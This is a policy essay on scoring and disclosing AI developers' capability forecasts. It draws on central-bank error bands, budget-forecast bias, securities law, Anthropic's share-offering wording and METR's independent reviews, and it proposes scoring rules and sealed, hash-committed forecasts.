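David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip developed a way for the Fed to show the uncertainty in its projections, most recently in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017). They collected 20 years of forecasts from several public and private forecasters and calculated the root mean squared error at each horizon, which is the square root of the average squared error. For example, errors of −1, 2, −2 and 1 points have an average square of 2.5, so their root mean squared error is about 1.6 points. A forecast of 3% then gets a band from 1.4% to 4.6%, which should contain about 70% of outcomes if future errors resemble past ones.

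For interest rates two years ahead, the band was roughly two percentage points either side. In March 2021, the median policymaker expected a rate of 0.1% at the end of 2023, but readers could have seen from the band that 2% was quite possible. The rate ended above 5%, far outside the band. Bands based on past errors tend to be too narrow after a calm period, and Reifschneider and Tulip's estimates for interest rates and growth widened considerably once their data included the financial crisis.

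They also found that the forecasters were about equally accurate, so it was reasonable to pool their errors. Pooling would help with AI, because no single developer has a long enough record. The margin of error on an estimated band is about 1/√(2n) of its width, where n is the number of independent past errors. With nine errors, that is 24%. If four developers each forecast six measures every quarter, they would produce 96 errors in a year, and the margin would fall to about 7%. The true margin would be larger, because the same surprise would affect all four developers' forecasts and their errors would not be independent. The developers would also have to forecast the same measures, which they don't do now.

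### The Bernanke review

Since 1996, the Bank of England has shown the uncertainty in its forecasts with fan charts, whose shaded bands spread out from the central forecast. After British inflation passed 11% in 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened badly, but so had other forecasters'. He was more critical of the Bank's outdated software and its main economic model, which staff had patched repeatedly.

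Bernanke recommended scrapping the fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to rely less on its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios that showed, for instance, what it would do if wages rose faster than expected. He also wanted staff to report significant forecast errors and explain them. He left open whether the Bank should publish a path for interest rates.

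The Bank has since made more use of scenarios, and since November 2025 its minutes have included each committee member's own explanation of their vote. It is too early to tell whether these changes have left the public better informed. Scenarios also make a forecaster harder to grade, because if the Bank publishes three without probabilities and one of them happens, the outcome doesn't show whether the Bank forecast well or badly.

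### Giving the forecast to someone else

The evidence is stronger for having forecasts made by people who don't benefit from them. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Jeffrey Frankel, 2011) examined official forecasts in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger during booms.

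The over-optimism in government forecasts was also larger in euro area countries, which had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. A government over the limit could cut spending, or it could take the easier option of forecasting enough growth to bring the deficit back under 3%. The limit therefore seems to have made the forecasts worse.

Chile avoided the problem. Its budget rule depends on the economy's long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, and panels of independent experts estimate both. Frankel found no excess optimism in Chile's official forecasts, even in booms. One country is weak evidence, and the copper price rose strongly in the years he studied, which would have made almost any Chilean forecast look cautious. But Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) later found less bias in euro area countries where an independent institution made the budget forecasts.

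Making forecasters independent removes a motive for bias, but their forecasts can still be biased for other reasons. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which took over the Treasury's forecasts in 2010, spent much of the following decade predicting a recovery in productivity growth that didn't happen.

A safety rule that imposes duties when a developer forecasts that it will cross a threshold gives the developer a reason not to forecast it, just as the deficit limit in Frankel's study gave governments a reason to forecast growth. If a law ever attaches serious restrictions to such a forecast, someone besides the developer should also make one.

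### What the law requires now

Three sets of rules bear directly on developers' forecasts:

| Rules | What they require | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | An estimate of when a model will pass the highest risk tier the developer has reached | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary at most | None under the code itself; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
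| California's SB 53 | No forecast, but no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Everyone | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US securities law | No forecast, but no material falsehoods or misleading omissions in a share offering | Investors | Damages to investors |

The European code comes closest to a forecasting rule. Developers that sign its safety chapter divide each serious risk into tiers, and must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached. They must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a time range or probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some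 other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The code lets a developer give an estimate as wide as "between 2027 and 2035", which would almost never be wrong. It also doesn't require anyone to score the estimate later or guarantee that the public will see it. Developers publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that is needed to deal with the risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material.

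California's law, in force since January 2026, exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest forecast that proves wrong should not be penalised. That exemption is sensible, but the law will be hard to apply to statements that are accurate but incomplete. In August, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but it did not say how close its private estimate was to a doubling. To penalise such an omission, the state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would have to show that it was material and overcome the good-faith exemption. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also tiny for these companies. It is about 0.002% of the $56 billion that Anthropic hoped to raise at the bottom of its price range.

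### The safe harbour and Anthropic's share offering

Under a safe harbour that Congress added to American securities law in 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a company's forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, investors have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

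The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes such a sale on its cover, so the safe harbour doesn't protect Anthropic's forecasts in the document. Anthropic's earlier forecasts as a private company weren't protected either, because the safe harbour covers only companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.

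Investors who buy in an offering can also sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic still has some defences, since an older SEC rule protects forecasts in such filings if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis, and courts give weight to specific warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would want to know.

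Companies respond to these rules by warning about almost every risk they can. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* describes more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing. A company can get into trouble for leaving a risk out but hardly ever for including one, so a general warning in a filing is weak evidence that the company thinks the danger is close.

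Changes in the wording are more informative. Zinner compared three versions of the paragraph about AI speeding up Anthropic's research:

| Filing date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it had not designated any current model as exceeding its threshold |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
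| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold, and it dropped the sentence about current models |

Anthropic based the determination on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, it had written that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction. But Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so a reader can't score the forecast behind the determination.

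Securities law may have helped prompt these admissions. American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described something as only a possibility after it had happened, so lawyers have good reason to change "may not identify" to "have not identified". Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. But the law can't fully explain the admissions, because METR published its findings on 5 November, between the second and third versions.

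A document for investors is still a poor substitute for one written for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the original filing played down the danger a good deal and that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus that would cover the risks to everyone else. An investor prospectus can omit some of those risks because the law requires companies to disclose facts that matter to a reasonable investor. A harm that falls entirely on other people matters to an investor only if it could lead to lawsuits, new rules or lost customers.

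### Who chooses the reviewer, who redacts and who publishes

An outside reviewer could check a forecast's basis without making it public. How far readers can trust the review depends on its terms, which have varied a lot:

| Review | Who chose the reviewer | Who could remove material | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot study of four developers, early 2026 | The developers agreed to take part and could leave silently | Each developer, for its own non-public information | METR, without needing approval |
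| METR's assessment of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic invited METR | Anthropic, but METR could disclose that it had done so | METR |
| Britain's budget forecasts | The finance minister appoints the forecaster's chair, with a parliamentary committee's consent | The forecaster decides what to print | The forecaster |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges the limits of its pilot. Any company could have withdrawn, for any reason, before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew in addition to the four named. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says that its need for good relations with developers influenced these choices.

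The terms have improved since then. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article for a Japanese news site, adds that the team has six members, that Anthropic gave them company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Chan and Huamani report that donations fund METR, though companies let it use their models for free.

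Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and an experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much that can distort their findings. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. METR isn't a paid auditor and has criticised Anthropic in public, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over. But a regulator could copy the design by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers.

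Redaction is harder to fix. In November the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report, again citing competitive reasons. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. A legislature that wants to see such evidence will probably have to require its disclosure by law and provide a secure way to read it. Britain's budget forecaster already has a legal right to the government information it reasonably needs.

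California's law offers a partial model. If a developer redacts a document that the law requires, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, but no rule requires it to publish that text afterwards.

Even an ideal reviewer needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Without an agreed measure, an auditor can confirm that a company believes a risk is low, but not that the belief is correct.

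### OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

OpenAI has asked for rules that could supply such a measure. In September 2026 it wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wants regulators to require the same. Three days later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's wider proposals, including mandatory national safety rules and shared measures of this progress. Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, also endorsed a California bill on standards for AI auditors and another on designating independent assessors.

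Critics doubt that OpenAI's lobbying matches its words. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York state assembly member Alex Bores points to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Lehane, however, lists independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI has supported. Both could be right if OpenAI opposed one version of the audit requirement and backed another. Lehane also says the company now supports some California bills it had previously declined to endorse.

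Tracking could give graders of forecasts an accepted figure for the pace of AI research, which they now lack. Developers shouldn't be the only ones who choose the measure. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, for example, measures effort rather than results. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and warns that the easiest ones to collect are often hard to interpret.

### Would penalties only produce silence?

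The main objection to all such rules is that forecasters who suffer for being wrong will say less, and there is decent evidence for this. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 companies before and after the 1995 safe harbour reduced their legal risk. Afterwards, more of the companies published forecasts of sales and earnings, and the increase was larger among those more likely to face lawsuits. The researchers didn't find that the forecasts had become worse. Many things changed for technology companies in the mid-1990s, but the link with legal risk makes the safe harbour a likely cause.

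A small model shows why penalties can silence exactly the forecasts that readers need. Suppose a developer believes that it will reach a milestone on time with probability p, and publishes a probability q. A scorer squares the gap between q and the outcome, as with Legg's forecast of AGI. The average penalty is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only if the developer publishes its true belief, so the score rewards honesty. The other term is the price of uncertainty, which even an honest forecaster pays. Now add a benefit of 0.2q, because investors like high numbers. The developer's best choice is to publish p + 0.1, or 100% if that would go over, but it also has the option of publishing nothing:

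| True belief | Best number to publish | Payoff from publishing | Payoff from silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | +0.15 | 0 | Publish |
| 50% | 60% | −0.14 | 0 | Stay silent |
| 5% | 15% | −0.03 | 0 | Stay silent |

Readers would then hear only from developers that were nearly certain of success. A larger penalty would reduce the exaggeration but give developers more reason to stay silent.

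The remedy is to penalize developers for skipping questions. If the scorer treats a skipped question as an answer of 50%, the developer receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, and it does better by publishing in all three cases. This only works if someone else writes the list of questions, since a developer that chose its own could stick to easy ones. A public table of scores, without fines, would probably be enough for companies that care what investors and recruits think of them. Courts could then keep their attention on statements that the speaker didn't believe.

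Using probabilities also addresses the complaint that a firm date makes an honest forecaster look foolish. A developer that gives a milestone a 30% chance by March 2028 hasn't promised it, and readers learn something from the number that they wouldn't from the word "plausible". Judging a developer takes many such forecasts, which is another reason to ask for a lot of small ones.

Scenarios also help when a developer is unsure how soon it will have more compute. The developer could publish one forecast for a doubling of its compute and another for a quadrupling, and a grader would score only the forecast whose condition came true. The developer would have to state the conditions precisely and give probabilities within each scenario. Otherwise it could escape judgement as easily as a central bank that publishes three scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

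### Sealed forecasts

Sealing forecasts would address developers' fear that publishing them would help rivals. A developer adds a long random string to its forecast so that nobody can guess the text, runs both through a cryptographic hash function, and publishes the short fingerprint this produces. Nobody can recover the forecast from the fingerprint, but when the developer later reveals the text and the string, anyone can run the function again and check that the result matches the published fingerprint.

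The Fed does a low-tech version of this by releasing its staff forecasts after a delay, which made the Romers' study possible. A secret forecast also can't influence investors or rivals, so if it proves correct, it is better evidence of the developer's foresight than a published one would be, though the developer could still work to make it come true.

A developer could seal eight forecasts, each naming a different quarter, and open only the one that proved correct. To prevent this, an outside body would have to keep a numbered register, limit each developer to one answer per question, and open every answer on a fixed date, even if the developer objected. For AI, a delay of 12 to 18 months might be enough, because technical secrets go out of date quickly. Anthropic could have started with the forecasts about future models that it kept out of METR's published assessment.

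A sealed forecast can't warn anyone in time. A regulator could avoid this problem by reading the forecasts immediately and publishing them later. Under the European code, the AI Office already receives developers' estimates of when their models will reach the next risk tier, so it could ask for them in a standard form and release them once the estimated dates have passed. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, so publication would probably require the developers' consent or a change in the law.
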